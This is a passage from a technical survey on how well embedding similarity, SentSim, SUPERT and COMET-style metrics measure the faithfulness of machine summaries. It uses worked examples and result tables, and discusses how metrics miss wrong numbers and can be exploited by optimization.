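The loss of detail is worse when one vector stands for a whole text. Suppose a source contains ten facts and its vector is the average of ten fact vectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A copy of the source changes one fact, and the false version has a cosine of s with the true one. When we multiply the two sums of vectors, the nine unchanged facts contribute 1 each and the changed fact contributes s. Each sum has length √10, so the cosine between source and copy is

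(9 + s) / 10.

"Six months" and "nine months" have similar embeddings, so s might be 0.8, which gives a cosine of 0.98. Even an unrelated replacement, with s = 0, gives 0.90. The facts in a real text share a topic, so their vectors overlap. If different facts had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the wrong number of months would give a cosine of 0.996.

Omissions lower the score much more. With the vectors at right angles again, a faithful summary that contains m of the ten facts has a cosine of √(m/10) with the source, or 0.63 for four facts. A summary with six facts, one of them false, scores higher, at (5 + 0.8)/√60 = 0.75, because it mentions more of the source. Whole-text cosine therefore behaves more like a measure of coverage than of faithfulness. It is a crude measure of coverage, since trivial facts count as much as important ones.

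Adeola (2026) found much the same with a real embedding model in *Focus On Facts*. For each of 8,327 test passages, averaging about 116 words, a language model wrote a near-copy with one altered fact, such as beryllium for magnesium, and a faithful rewrite in a different style. The mean cosine with the original was 0.992 for the altered copy and 0.827 for the faithful rewrite, and the altered copy was closer in 99.58% of cases. This is a hard test, because the rewrites were several times as long as the originals and greater length lowered their similarity. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrites expanded least, the altered copy's cosine was higher by 0.12 on average. The model uses the embedding of the last token rather than an average over tokens, so the problem is not limited to mean pooling.

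Adeola also used this model to compare the SummEval summaries with their sources. The cosine similarity had a Spearman correlation of 0.41 with relevance but only 0.21 with consistency, which is the order expected from the arithmetic.

Training the model to prefer the faithful rewrite raised its accuracy from 0.42% to 29%, but its correlation with consistency on SummEval fell to 0.02 and with relevance to 0.12. The rewrites in the training data kept every fact, so the model had learned to treat missing facts as a difference in content, and every summary leaves facts out. For one summary about a footballer, which the experts had given full marks for consistency, the cosine similarity dropped from 0.91 to 0.45.

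### Matching sentence by sentence

One way to keep omissions from lowering the score is to compare each summary sentence with only the closest sentence in the source. Fischer, Remus and Biemann (2022) call this method SentSim in *Measuring Faithfulness of Abstractive Summaries*. Its precision is

P = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(dᵢ, sⱼ),

where the s are the N sentences of the summary and the d are the sentences of the source. This is BERTScore precision with sentences in place of tokens.

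Suppose each sentence of the ten-fact source contains two facts and the summaries copy its sentences. The faithful summary with four facts now scores 1. In the six-fact summary, the sentence with the false fact has a cosine of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.90 with its original, so the summary scores (1 + 1 + 0.90)/3 = 0.97. The faithful summary now ranks higher, but only because omissions no longer lower the score. Averaging still dilutes the false fact, and a copy of the entire source with one wrong fact would score 0.98, as before.

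*Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries* (Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez, 2024) tested different ways of dividing the texts. Its SBERTScore is SentSim with SBERT embeddings. The study measured balanced accuracy on nine sets of news summaries that people had marked as consistent or inconsistent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that a metric accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

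| How the source is encoded | How the summary is encoded | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sentences | Separate sentences | 0.779 |
| Separate sentences | Whole text | 0.746 |
| Whole text | Whole text | 0.684 |
| Whole text | Separate sentences | 0.576 |
| Average of its sentence vectors | Average of its sentence vectors | 0.512 |

Encoding the source as a whole hurt performance partly because the model's length limit cut off the end of 46% of the articles. Averaging the sentence vectors cuts nothing off, but it still did hardly better than guessing.

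Two results from the previous section also hold for sentence embeddings. SBERTScore was useless against reference summaries (0.499), and its precision against the source was better than its recall (0.779 to 0.644). BERTScore precision against the source reached 0.759, so comparing sentences instead of words helped only a little.

SBERTScore's overall figure of 0.779 also overstates how well it does on either collection alone. It reached only 0.720 on the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 0.605 on those from XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries are mostly faithful and mostly copied, and XSum summaries are neither, so a metric can probably gain accuracy on the combined set just by separating the two collections. On XSum alone, BERTScore was clearly better, at 0.695.

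SBERTScore and BERTScore also make different mistakes. On CNN/DailyMail, SBERTScore caught 45% of wrong noun phrases made from words in the source and accepted 52% of the correct summaries, while BERTScore caught 66% and accepted 34%. In an example from Ye and colleagues about liking rainy days, BERTScore gives 0.984 to a negated version of the sentence and 0.988 to a paraphrase, so it barely separates them. SBERTScore separates them much better, with 0.720 and 0.975, but it gives 0.701 to a sentence about listening to music on rainy days, which doesn't contradict the original. A low SBERTScore therefore doesn't distinguish a contradiction from a change of subject.

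### How SentSim compares with other faithfulness metrics

Fischer and colleagues compared SentSim with six other methods on the 2,000 XSum summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues, the SummEval consistency ratings, and 373 sentences from news articles, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. The first two columns show Spearman correlations, and the last shows how often each method scored the correct sentence higher.

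| Method | XSum | SummEval | Correct sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.17 | 77.5% |
| Entailment checker | 0.42 | 0.22 | 88.5% |
| SentSim | 0.39 | 0.24 | 69.7% |
| Matching who did what to whom | 0.38 | 0.13 | 69.4% |
| Matching names | 0.26 | 0.12 | 29.5% |
| Questions and answers | 0.26 | 0.13 | 71.9% |
| Matching extracted relations | 0.19 | 0.10 | 49.0% |

Matching names does worse than guessing in the last column because the correct and incorrect sentences usually contain the same names, and the resulting ties count as mistakes.

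SentSim's correlation of 0.24 is the highest on SummEval, but it is still weak. Fischer and colleagues developed all the methods with XSum in mind, so SummEval gives a better idea of how the methods would do on new data. The correlations also depend on how people rated the summaries. The XSum ratings are roughly the share of words outside any hallucinated passage. As Fischer and colleagues note, "I hate you" as a summary of "I love you" would get about two thirds by that method, though a rater using a five-point scale would probably put it near the bottom. A rating that averages over words suits BERTScore, which does the same.

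The version of SentSim in the XSum column compares sentences by the words they share, without using embeddings. Its correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.37 for SBERT-style cosine similarity. Embeddings were more useful for choosing between a correct and an incorrect sentence, where cosine similarity picked the correct one 68% of the time and word overlap 56%. The 69.7% in the table comes from using BERTScore to compare the sentences.

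Fischer and colleagues then checked 50 XSum summaries that SentSim had scored too high and 50 that it had scored too low. In 56% of the low scores, a summary sentence paraphrased several source sentences, so no single source sentence matched it well. In 52% of the high scores, common words such as "the" and "of" had inflated the similarity or produced a wrong match. They conclude that matching each summary sentence with a single source sentence is a poor way to measure faithfulness. One-to-one matching may also help explain SBERTScore's weak result on XSum, where a summary is usually one sentence that condenses a whole article.

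Better embeddings would solve only part of the problem, because the similarity measure has to meet two conflicting demands. Fischer (2021) illustrates them in *Finding Factual Inconsistencies in Abstractive Summaries*, the thesis behind the later paper. The measure should place "Joe Biden meets Angela Merkel" close to a sentence about the American president meeting the German chancellor, even though the two share hardly any words. It should also place "Albert Einstein died in 1955" far from "Albert Einstein was born in 1955", despite their nearly identical wording.

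### Wording and meaning in newer embedding models

According to the 2025 survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, all these methods assume that a faithful model's output should lie close to its sources in the embedding space. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that small edits that change a sentence's meaning still move its embedding very little. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants. Adding the harmless words "very well" produces a sentence with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the original produces one with 0.98. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other edits like this, including swapping subject and object or attaching an adjective to the wrong noun.

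In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined working software that used a cosine threshold to decide whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The software missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", with a cosine of 0.96. Changes to quantities, the kind of error in the nine-months summary, were among the hardest to detect.

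Frias attributes this to a difference in how people write. Reversing an instruction may take one word, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly all of them, so a measure that responds mostly to wording will score the reversal higher. To control for this, Frias built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original. The two best of nine embedding setups then scored a paraphrase above a reversal about 79% to 90% of the time. The test was small, with ten pairs of each type, and real summaries are not balanced in this way, but the result suggests that good embeddings do capture a reversal and that differences in wording usually hide it.

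In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested embeddings on hallucinations written by language models. The study set a threshold that catches about 95% of the hallucinations and counted how many faithful texts it wrongly flagged. When Sinha made false answers by swapping answers between questions, a combination of cosine similarity, entailment and token matching flagged no correct answers. On HaluEval, a collection of subtly false answers by ChatGPT, cosine similarity alone flagged every correct answer, with both an open model and a large OpenAI embedding model.

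Sinha also tried the combined score on 300 outputs from RAGTruth, a dataset that includes summaries by GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models, and it wrongly flagged 90% of the faithful summaries. On HaluEval, a small GPT-4o model acting as judge wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct answers but caught only 67% of the false ones. Sinha estimates that the combined score would wrongly flag about 78% of the correct answers at the same detection rate.

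The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of semantic similarity, which Sinha blames for these failures. The entailment model on its own also flagged every correct answer on HaluEval, and entailment models did much better in the study by Fischer and colleagues. The contrast between swapped and subtly false answers is more informative. Embeddings can detect a text about the wrong thing, so they would probably reject a summary of a different article, but they can miss a plausible wrong detail because it leaves the topic unchanged.

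Embeddings can still help detect hallucinations in methods that ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a warning. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) found that embedding similarity worked as well as an entailment model for comparing such answers. The best setting counted answers as similar only if they were nearly identical in meaning. However, these methods test only whether the answers are consistent, so they can miss an unsupported claim that several summaries repeat.

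### How SUPERT builds its own reference

Gao, Zhao and Eger (2020) designed *SUPERT* to measure relevance, which they define as how much of the salient information in the source documents a summary covers. It is intended for summaries of several documents on one topic, and it needs neither human references nor human ratings.

1. It selects important sentences from each source document, in the best version simply the first 10 or 15. Together they form the pseudo-reference.
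2. SBERT produces embeddings for the tokens of the pseudo-reference and the summary. SUPERT skips the pooling step, so each token keeps its own vector.
3. It aligns the tokens of the two texts by word mover's distance and uses the result to score their overlap.

Word mover's distance is the least effort needed to turn one text into the other. Each text has a total weight of 1, divided among its tokens. Moving weight from a summary token i to a reference token j costs the amount moved, Fᵢⱼ, times the distance dᵢⱼ between their embeddings. The distance between the texts is the cheapest way of moving everything,

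min Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where each summary token must send out all its weight and each reference token must receive exactly its own. The alignment is soft because a token can divide its weight among several others. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019) had already combined this kind of distance with contextual embeddings in *MoverScore*, a metric that uses human references.

Ignoring "the", the bare-vote summary has two words, "council" and "voted", each with a weight of 1/2. It can be compared with a pseudo-reference containing "council", "voted", "close" and "bridge", each with a weight of 1/4. Half of each summary word's weight moves to the identical reference word, a distance of zero. The rest has to move to "bridge" and "close". If the distance from "council" to "bridge" is 0.7 and from "voted" to "close" is 0.8, the word mover's distance is 0.7/4 + 0.8/4, or about 0.38. BERTScore precision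 would be nearly perfect here, but word mover's distance also penalises the summary for the reference words it lacks.

A wrong number adds little to the distance between a summary and its pseudo-reference. If a pseudo-reference of ten content words contains "six", and the summary matches it except for having "nine" instead, only a tenth of the weight has to move. If the distance between the two words is 0.5, the total distance is 0.05.

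Chen, Li and King (2021) describe SUPERT's last step differently in *A Training-free and Reference-free Summarization Evaluation Metric*. They say it applies BERTScore instead of word mover's distance and averages the scores over the source documents. Results labelled "SUPERT" may therefore come from slightly different calculations.

### SUPERT's results on TAC'08 and TAC'09

Gao and colleagues tested SUPERT on two collections from the Text Analysis Conference, TAC'08 and TAC'09, which have 48 and 44 topics. Each topic has ten news articles, four reference summaries and more than 50 machine-written summaries of at most 100 words. The human ratings are Pyramid scores. Annotators break the reference summaries into units of content, give more weight to units that several references share, and add up the weights of the units that appear in a summary. A false statement adds nothing to the score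 and can lower it only by taking up space, so these tests measure relevance and give almost no information about hallucination.

The table shows Kendall's tau at summary level.

| Method | TAC'08 | TAC'09 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of pooled SBERT vectors, full source | 0.191 | 0.229 |
| Comparison of word frequencies, full source | 0.238 | 0.283 |
| Soft alignment of SBERT tokens, full source | 0.311 | 0.320 |
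| Soft alignment, first 10 sentences of each article | 0.332 | 0.333 |
| Soft alignment, first 15 sentences of each article | 0.327 | 0.340 |
| Soft alignment, best graph-based selection | 0.329 | 0.336 |
| ROUGE-1 with human references | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| MoverScore with human references | 0.507 | 0.550 |

Pooled SBERT vectors did worse than a simple comparison of word frequencies. Most of SUPERT's improvement came from aligning tokens instead of pooling them, which added 0.12 on TAC'08 and 0.09 on TAC'09. Replacing the full source with a pseudo-reference added only about 0.02 on each. That gain may be slightly overstated, because Gao and colleagues chose 10 sentences for one collection and 15 for the other after seeing the results.

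SUPERT also remained far behind the metrics that use human references. Those metrics have an advantage in this test because the Pyramid scores come from the same reference summaries. Still, a gap of about 0.2 suggests that the opening of an article is a poor substitute for a person's choice of what matters.

Gao and colleagues tried choosing sentences with more complex, graph-based methods that link similar sentences into a network and pick the most central ones. The versions that ignored a sentence's position did worse than using the full source. The best version kept the first ten sentences and added central sentences from later in the article, but it didn't beat the best simple rule on either collection.

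SUPERT's selection step therefore depends on the news convention of putting the main facts first, and does not analyze what a document is about. Gao and colleagues suggest using all the sentences when a sentence's position doesn't indicate its importance.

They also used SUPERT as a reward for training a summarizer. On TAC'08, the summarizer scored 0.102 on ROUGE-2, up from 0.090 with the better of two older rewards. ROUGE-2 measures overlap with the reference summaries, so the gain again concerns relevance, and nobody checked whether the new summaries were faithful.

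### True details that look unsupported

The articles in these collections average 24 sentences, so a ten-sentence pseudo-reference omits more than half of the average article. If a longer version of the bridge story announced a free ferry during the repairs in its twentieth sentence, the pseudo-reference would leave it out. A summary that mentioned the ferry would be faithful and probably more useful, but no word in the pseudo-reference would resemble "ferry", so the detail would raise the distance about as much as an invented tunnel would. The summary that wrongly says "nine months" would lose much less, because "six months" is in the opening. SUPERT could therefore rank a summary with a hallucination above one with a true detail.

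The problem may be smaller with ten articles on one topic than with a single article, because a detail near the end of one article can appear near the beginning of another.

A summary that copies the opening of the source will score very well on SUPERT, whether or not the opening contains what a reader needs, and it will also be faithful. As with BERTScore on CNN/DailyMail, copying could therefore make SUPERT scores correlate with consistency even if SUPERT detects no errors.

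### Weighting sentences by centrality

SUPERT treats all the sentences in its pseudo-reference as equally important. Chen and colleagues changed this by giving each sentence a weight based on its centrality, a measure of how well it represents the rest of the document that also favours early sentences. They keep the 12 most central sentences of each source and use embeddings of both tokens and sentences. With aᵢ as the weight of item i in the pseudo-reference, recall becomes

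R = Σᵢ aᵢ maxⱼ sim(rᵢ, xⱼ) / Σᵢ aᵢ,

where the r are the embeddings of the pseudo-reference and the x those of the summary. Precision stays unweighted.

Suppose the pseudo-reference is the original bridge story, with a weight of 1 for the sentence about the bridge and 0.2 for the one about the bakery. A summary gets a similarity of 0.98 for the sentence it repeats and 0.40 for the other. Without weights, the good summary, which repeats the bridge sentence, and the bakery summary both have a recall of 0.69. With weights, the good summary gets (0.98 + 0.2 × 0.40)/1.2 = 0.88 and the bakery summary gets 0.50. The weights help with relevance if the central sentences are the important ones.

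Chen and colleagues combine precision and recall in two ways. One treats recall as up to √2 times as important as precision, so that short summaries can't score well just by being precise. They then subtract a redundancy penalty based on how similar parts of the summary are to each other.

The gains over SUPERT were small. Kendall's tau with Pyramid scores rose from 0.334 to 0.339 on TAC'08, from 0.368 to 0.380 on TAC'09 and from 0.357 to 0.374 on TAC'11. For this comparison, SUPERT used the same selection of sentences as the new metric, so its figures differ from those Gao and colleagues reported.

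The centrality weights seem to contribute very little. When Chen and colleagues removed them, the Spearman correlations on the three TAC collections changed by 0.005 at most, and the one on TAC'09 rose slightly. On 1,996 summaries from CNN/DailyMail, the new metric correlated at 0.404 with ratings of overall quality, against 0.374 for SUPERT. Removing the weights lowered the new metric's correlation to 0.399, but removing the redundancy penalty lowered it to 0.382, so most of the improvement came from penalizing repetition.

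In tests on TAC'10, keeping very few sentences in the pseudo-reference lost important information, and keeping many added noise. Chen and colleagues found that both metrics were good at giving poor summaries low scores but had trouble giving good summaries high ones. They compared their metric with ratings of content, overall quality, grammar and redundancy, but not faithfulness.

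## COMET: translation quality estimation applied to summaries

BERTScore, SBERT and SUPERT turn embeddings into a score with a fixed formula, such as a cosine or a distance. COMET uses a small neural network trained on human ratings to weight the differences between two texts. The ratings are of translations because far more translations than summaries have been rated. In *From COMET to COMES*, Krubiński and Pecina (2022) count roughly 800,000 rated translations from the WMT competitions, while the largest collections of rated summaries have at most tens of thousands of entries. They therefore tested whether a metric trained on translations could also score summaries.

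### From three texts to one score

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes a metric that takes as input a source sentence, a machine translation of it and a human reference translation.

1. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, reads each text separately and produces an embedding for every token.
2. COMET averages the token embeddings of each text, as SBERT does. This gives one vector for the source (s), one for the machine translation (h) and one for the reference (r).
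3. It compares h with each of the other two vectors, multiplying them number by number (written ⊙) and also taking the size of each difference.
4. It joins the results into one long list, x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|], and a small network turns this list into a score.

Training adjusts both the network and XLM-RoBERTa to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and human scores.

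Suppose the vectors had two numbers each, with h = (0.8, 0.3) and s = (0.9, 0.5). Then h ⊙ s is (0.72, 0.15) and |h − s| is (0.1, 0.2). A cosine adds up the products and treats both positions alike, whereas COMET's network can learn that a gap in the second position usually goes with a bad rating and a gap in the first is harmless.

COMET-QE, the reference-free version, uses x = [h; s; h ⊙ s; |h − s|]. Rei, Farinha and colleagues (2021), in *Are References Really Needed?*, trained it on 795,269 translations in 33 language pairs, each with a human score for overall quality. On new translations it did about as well as the version with references. Its average Kendall's tau with human scores of single segments was 0.372, compared with 0.382. Rei and colleagues suggested that references could become redundant, which now looks premature. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the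 WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, concluded that references still help, because reference-based baselines beat large language models at scoring single segments.

COMET-QE can treat the source and the output differently, unlike the cosine of two SBERT vectors, because s and h each have their own place in the list. But it still compresses each text into a single vector, and this is the step where SBERT loses details such as a wrong number of months.

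### A good summary is a bad translation

A translation should keep everything in the source, and raters mark down omissions. In the scheme behind most of COMET's training data, a score of 0 means that the output preserves none of the meaning. A summary, however, is supposed to leave out most of the source. In a talk about their paper, Krubiński and Pecina (2023) also noted that a summary is normally in the same language as its source and much shorter, while a translation is in another language and about as long.

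Judged as a translation, the good summary of the bridge story is defective because it omits the bakery. Adding the bakery sentence would improve it by that standard but make it a worse summary. The bare-vote summary is completely faithful, but it would be a terrible translation. If COMET-QE scores summaries the way it learned to score translations, it should reward coverage, ignore poor focus, and give low scores to short summaries even when they contain no errors.

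The reference-based version should suffer less from this problem. A reference summary and a good summary leave out roughly the same content, so comparing them is more like comparing two translations of the same sentence.

### COMET and COMET-QE on SummEval

Krubiński and Pecina ran both versions on SummEval without further training. COMET gives only one score per summary, so they compared that score with each of the four human ratings. Where a metric needed a reference, they scored the summary against each of the 11 references and kept the highest result.

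They also built COMES, a version of COMET with four outputs, one each for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They had to both train and test on SummEval, so they used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the 100 articles into ten groups of ten, trained a model on eight groups, used the ninth to decide when to stop training, and scored the summaries in the tenth. They did this ten times, so that every summary was scored by a model trained without its article. Each summary had 11 references and three expert ratings, so 80 articles yielded 44,880 training examples.

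COMES has four versions, with or without references and with or without pre-training on translations. The pre-trained versions start from a trained COMET model, and the others from XLM-RoBERTa. The table shows system-level tau for consistency and relevance.

| Metric | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| COMET | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| COMET-QE | 0.72 | 0.54 |
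| COMES | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| COMES, pre-trained on translations | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| COMES without references | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| COMES without references, pre-trained on translations | 0.49 | 0.69 |

COMET-QE, the version of COMET that uses no reference, raised the correlation with expert judgements of consistency from 0.24 to 0.72 but lowered the correlation with relevance from 0.68 to 0.54. Of the 136 pairs of systems, COMET ordered 84 the same way as the experts on consistency, and COMET-QE ordered 117 the same way. On relevance, COMET agreed with the experts on 114 pairs and COMET-QE on 105. This difference of nine pairs is small given the dataset's wide confidence intervals.

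The gain of 33 pairs on consistency is harder to dismiss. A plausible cause is that the experts judged consistency against the article, which COMET-QE uses directly, while COMET also compares the summary with references that contain errors. But almost half of the pairs (66 of 136) compare two of the 12 systems with nearly perfect consistency ratings, so many of the pairs that COMET-QE got right may differ very little in faithfulness.

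Pre-training on translations lowered the reference-free COMES's score on consistency from 0.76 to 0.49. The translation data can't be harmful in themselves, because COMET-QE was trained only on them and reached 0.72. Krubiński and Pecina don't explain the drop. The pre-trained model may not have adapted enough to summaries, since they trained it at about a third of the usual learning rate. A check they ran for another purpose fits this explanation. When they trained on all the articles and tested on the same ones, the reference-free COMES reached 0.93 on consistency without pre-training but only 0.78 with it, so the pre-trained model fitted even its own training data less closely.

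COMES's results on SummEval probably overstate how well it works. The cross-validation kept the test articles separate, but all 17 summarization systems appear in both the training and the test data. A model could learn to recognize a system's style and give its summaries the scores that system usually gets, which would raise the model's system-level tau. Results on other datasets, with other systems, are therefore a better guide to its performance.

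### Three more sets of ratings

Krubiński and Pecina next tested all the metrics on REALSumm, which has 100 CNN/DailyMail articles with summaries by 25 systems. Its human scores are based on how many content units from the reference summary a reader can infer from each system's summary, so they measure only coverage. They also used two sets of ratings that Stiennon and colleagues had collected in 2020 while training a summarizer on human feedback, one for CNN/DailyMail articles and one for Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Raters scored overall quality, coverage, coherence and accuracy. Accuracy is the closest of the four to faithfulness. The system-level taus below use the recall versions of ROUGE-1 and BERTScore for REALSumm and the F1 versions for the other datasets.

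| Human ratings | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | COMET | COMET-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALSumm, content units | 0.779 | 0.538 | 0.457 | 0.745 |
| CNN/DailyMail, overall | 0.647 | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.922 |
| CNN/DailyMail, coverage | 0.621 | 0.595 | 0.817 | 0.895 |
| CNN/DailyMail, accuracy | 0.752 | 0.725 | 0.686 | 0.660 |
| TL;DR, overall | 0.545 | 0.424 | 0.727 | 0.545 |
| TL;DR, coverage | 0.576 | 0.455 | 0.758 | 0.576 |
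| TL;DR, accuracy | 0.000 | −0.121 | −0.061 | 0.121 |

COMET-QE's correlation of 0.922 is one of the highest in the literature on these metrics, but it is little evidence of how well COMET-QE detects hallucination. For every metric in the table, the correlation with overall quality is within about 0.03 of its correlation with coverage, so the raters must have ranked the systems almost identically on the two. On accuracy, COMET-QE is the worst of the four metrics on CNN/DailyMail, and ROUGE-1 is the best. None of the four is much use for judging accuracy on the Reddit posts.

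The same strength in coverage appears on REALSumm, where COMET-QE did far better than COMET, although ROUGE-2 recall beat both, at 0.853. This fits the idea that a model trained on translations rewards summaries for leaving little out. It also helps explain why COMET-QE did well on REALSumm but worse than COMET on SummEval's relevance, which also takes irrelevant content into account.

On TL;DR, the reference-based COMET did clearly better than COMET-QE for both overall quality and coverage. Krubiński and Pecina don't say why the order changed. A reference may help more when the source is unusual, and Reddit posts are much less like the news text in COMET-QE's training data. With so few systems, the difference could also be a chance result on this dataset.

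COMES transferred badly to data outside SummEval. On REALSumm, the best of its reference-free outputs was the one trained on consistency, with a correlation of 0.592, well below COMET-QE's 0.745. The output trained on relevance reached only 0.490, even though REALSumm measures coverage, not faithfulness. On the CNN/DailyMail ratings, the coherence output of the reference-based COMES had a correlation of 0.264 with coherence, while its relevance output reached 0.627. Outside SummEval, the labels on the four outputs are therefore not a reliable guide to what each one measures.

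In their talk, Krubiński and Pecina recommended COMET-QE for comparing summarization systems. The TL;DR results do not fit this recommendation, and neither do their tests on single summaries in other languages, where COMET-QE did much worse than COMET. In the talk, they also called the results of training on one dataset and testing on others inconsistent.

### Articles that don't fit

XLM-RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, which is plenty for a sentence to be translated, but only 48% of the SummEval articles fit. Krubiński and Pecina hope that the lost text doesn't matter much, since the model still receives 92% of the tokens in an average article. However, all of the lost text comes from the longer articles. If an article has 1,000 tokens, roughly the second half is cut off, and a true detail from there has no more support in the input than an invented one. SUPERT has a similar problem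 with its pseudo-references.

*Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics* (2022) handles long translations by scoring one sentence at a time and giving COMET-QE the preceding sentences of the source and the translation as context. This works because every translated sentence has its own source sentence. A summary sentence may condense several sentences from different parts of the article, so a program would first have to find those sentences.

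### Wrong numbers and empty outputs

COMET's training should in principle make it better than cosine similarity at detecting that "nine months" is wrong. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) tested how sensitive it is to such errors. They had a translation model produce 100 translations of each sentence, from German to English or English to German. They then used a metric to compare each translation with all the others, and chose the one with the highest average score. If a metric penalizes some kind of error too lightly, the chosen translations will contain more of it.

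In one case, the source said that a musician left his band in 1970, but the output selected with COMET said 1980. Overall, 7.2% of the numbers were wrong in outputs selected with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on more detailed error annotations. The rates were 4.4% with BLEU and 4.6% with chrF++, which only count matching words or characters. Outputs selected with COMET also had more misspelled or altered names in most comparisons. Retraining COMET with artificial errors of these kinds reduced the weakness but didn't remove it.

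In an earlier WMT test, COMET mostly scored a correct human translation above a copy in which only the numbers had been changed. But it penalises wrong numbers too lightly, so a translation with a wrong year can outscore a correct one if its wording is smoother elsewhere. Amrhein and Sennrich found far fewer wrong numbers in translations produced by the usual search method, so this weakness would be hard to detect in tests on systems that rarely make such errors. Their experiments used the reference-based COMET on translations, and nobody has repeated them with COMET-QE on summaries.

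Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested more extreme inputs in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*. They used two newer models, COMET-22, which needs a reference, and CometKiwi, which doesn't. Both normally give scores between 0 and 1. An empty output got 0.34 to 0.39 from COMET-22 and 0.32 to 0.54 from CometKiwi, depending on the languages, while a real translation system averaged about 0.8. For German to English, CometKiwi scored 8 of the system's 550 translations below an empty output. Zouhar and colleagues think the models didn't learn to give empty outputs 0 because there were none in the training data.

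Training COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German examples raised its average score for the same test translations from 0.770 to 0.790. A COMET score therefore depends partly on how good the translations in its training data were. Those data included no summaries, so there is no particular reason to treat 0.8 as a safe threshold for them.

### Reference-free metrics as implicit generators

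A more general objection applies to COMET-QE and every other reference-free metric. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, start from the observation that a system that writes summaries or translations works by scoring possible outputs y for an input x and looking for the best one. A reference-free metric M also scores an output using only x and y. One can therefore use it as a generator, by searching for

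g(x) = argmaxᵧ M(x, y),

the output that the metric scores highest. A reference-based metric can't do this on a new text because it needs a human reference as well.

They conclude that the best possible system according to the metric is the metric's own generator, and that other systems will score higher the more their outputs resemble that generator's. They also conclude that the metric will penalize outputs that are better than its generator's, including those written by people, because they are different.

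They tested the argument with three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns it, so they used that model's own translations. For COMET-QE, they took a strong translation system's most probable candidates and kept the one with the highest score. For summaries they used QuestEval, which generates questions from both the article and the summary and checks whether each text's questions can be answered from the other. They built summaries by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the QuestEval score most.

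Each of the three searches beat every existing system on the metric it targeted. For German to English, the COMET-QE score rose to 0.478, from 0.347 for the best system in the 2019 WMT competition. Many of the results scored average or worse on reference-based metrics, and on REALSumm the summaries built for QuestEval had some of the lowest ROUGE-2 scores. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a terrible hangover. Prism-src gave a higher score to a translation in which he has a powerful cat, because "Kater" can mean either "hangover" or "cat".

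Deutsch and colleagues then used the outputs of these searches as pseudo-references. Systems whose translations were closer to COMET-QE's pseudo-references by BERTScore also got higher COMET-QE scores, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.92. The average correlation was 0.95 for Prism-src. It was 0.88 for QuestEval, where a question-answering metric replaced BERTScore.

These correlations are weaker evidence of bias than they appear. If the outputs a metric scores highest are good, better systems will produce outputs that resemble them, and even an unbiased metric will show a high correlation. A more direct test is whether the metric ranks systems with similar outputs higher than people do. Agrawal and colleagues ran such a test on Prism-src in 2021 and found no sign that it did. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists, but that the earlier study found no evidence that it harmed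 the rankings. They had no human ratings of the outputs from their own searches and judged them with reference-based metrics.

Deutsch and colleagues also cite as evidence of bias against human writing that QuestEval scored nearly all systems above the human reference summaries. They assume the references are better, which is wrong for consistency on SummEval. The experts rated the references below most of the systems on consistency, and a good faithfulness metric should do the same.

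COMET-QE showed less of this bias than the other two, which Deutsch and colleagues attribute to its training on human ratings, including ratings of human translations. In tests by Rei and colleagues, the version trained on detailed error annotations agreed with the raters in all 37 comparisons between a human translator and a machine. But CometKiwi, a successor, did much worse on a different kind of text in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025). It scored Google Translate highest and the official human translation lowest, which didn't match how people ranked them. The study attributes this to COMET's tendency to score literal translations higher.

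The risk of optimizing against a metric is better established. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) uses COMET-QE and similar metrics to choose among candidate translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour systems that do this, and says that human ratings will replace it. A team that uses COMET-QE to pick its summaries would likewise need another way to evaluate them.

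Deutsch and colleagues tested COMET-QE only on translations. A perfect translation from English into English would be a complete copy, so if their argument also holds for summaries, COMET-QE may give its highest score to a near copy of the article, which would be faithful but useless as a summary.

They make a partial exception for faithfulness, because people judge it against the source and a reference adds no obvious benefit. They accept reference-free metrics of faithfulness as diagnostic tools, for example to study what a system gets wrong, but not as scores to maximize. They don't offer an alternative that avoids the biases.

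### Newer COMET models on summaries

Recent studies that apply COMET to summaries mostly use it with reference summaries. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, uses COMET-22 but leaves out the source article because it treats evaluation as comparing a summary with a human-written one. Leaving it out avoids the length limit but prevents the metric from checking the summary against the article.

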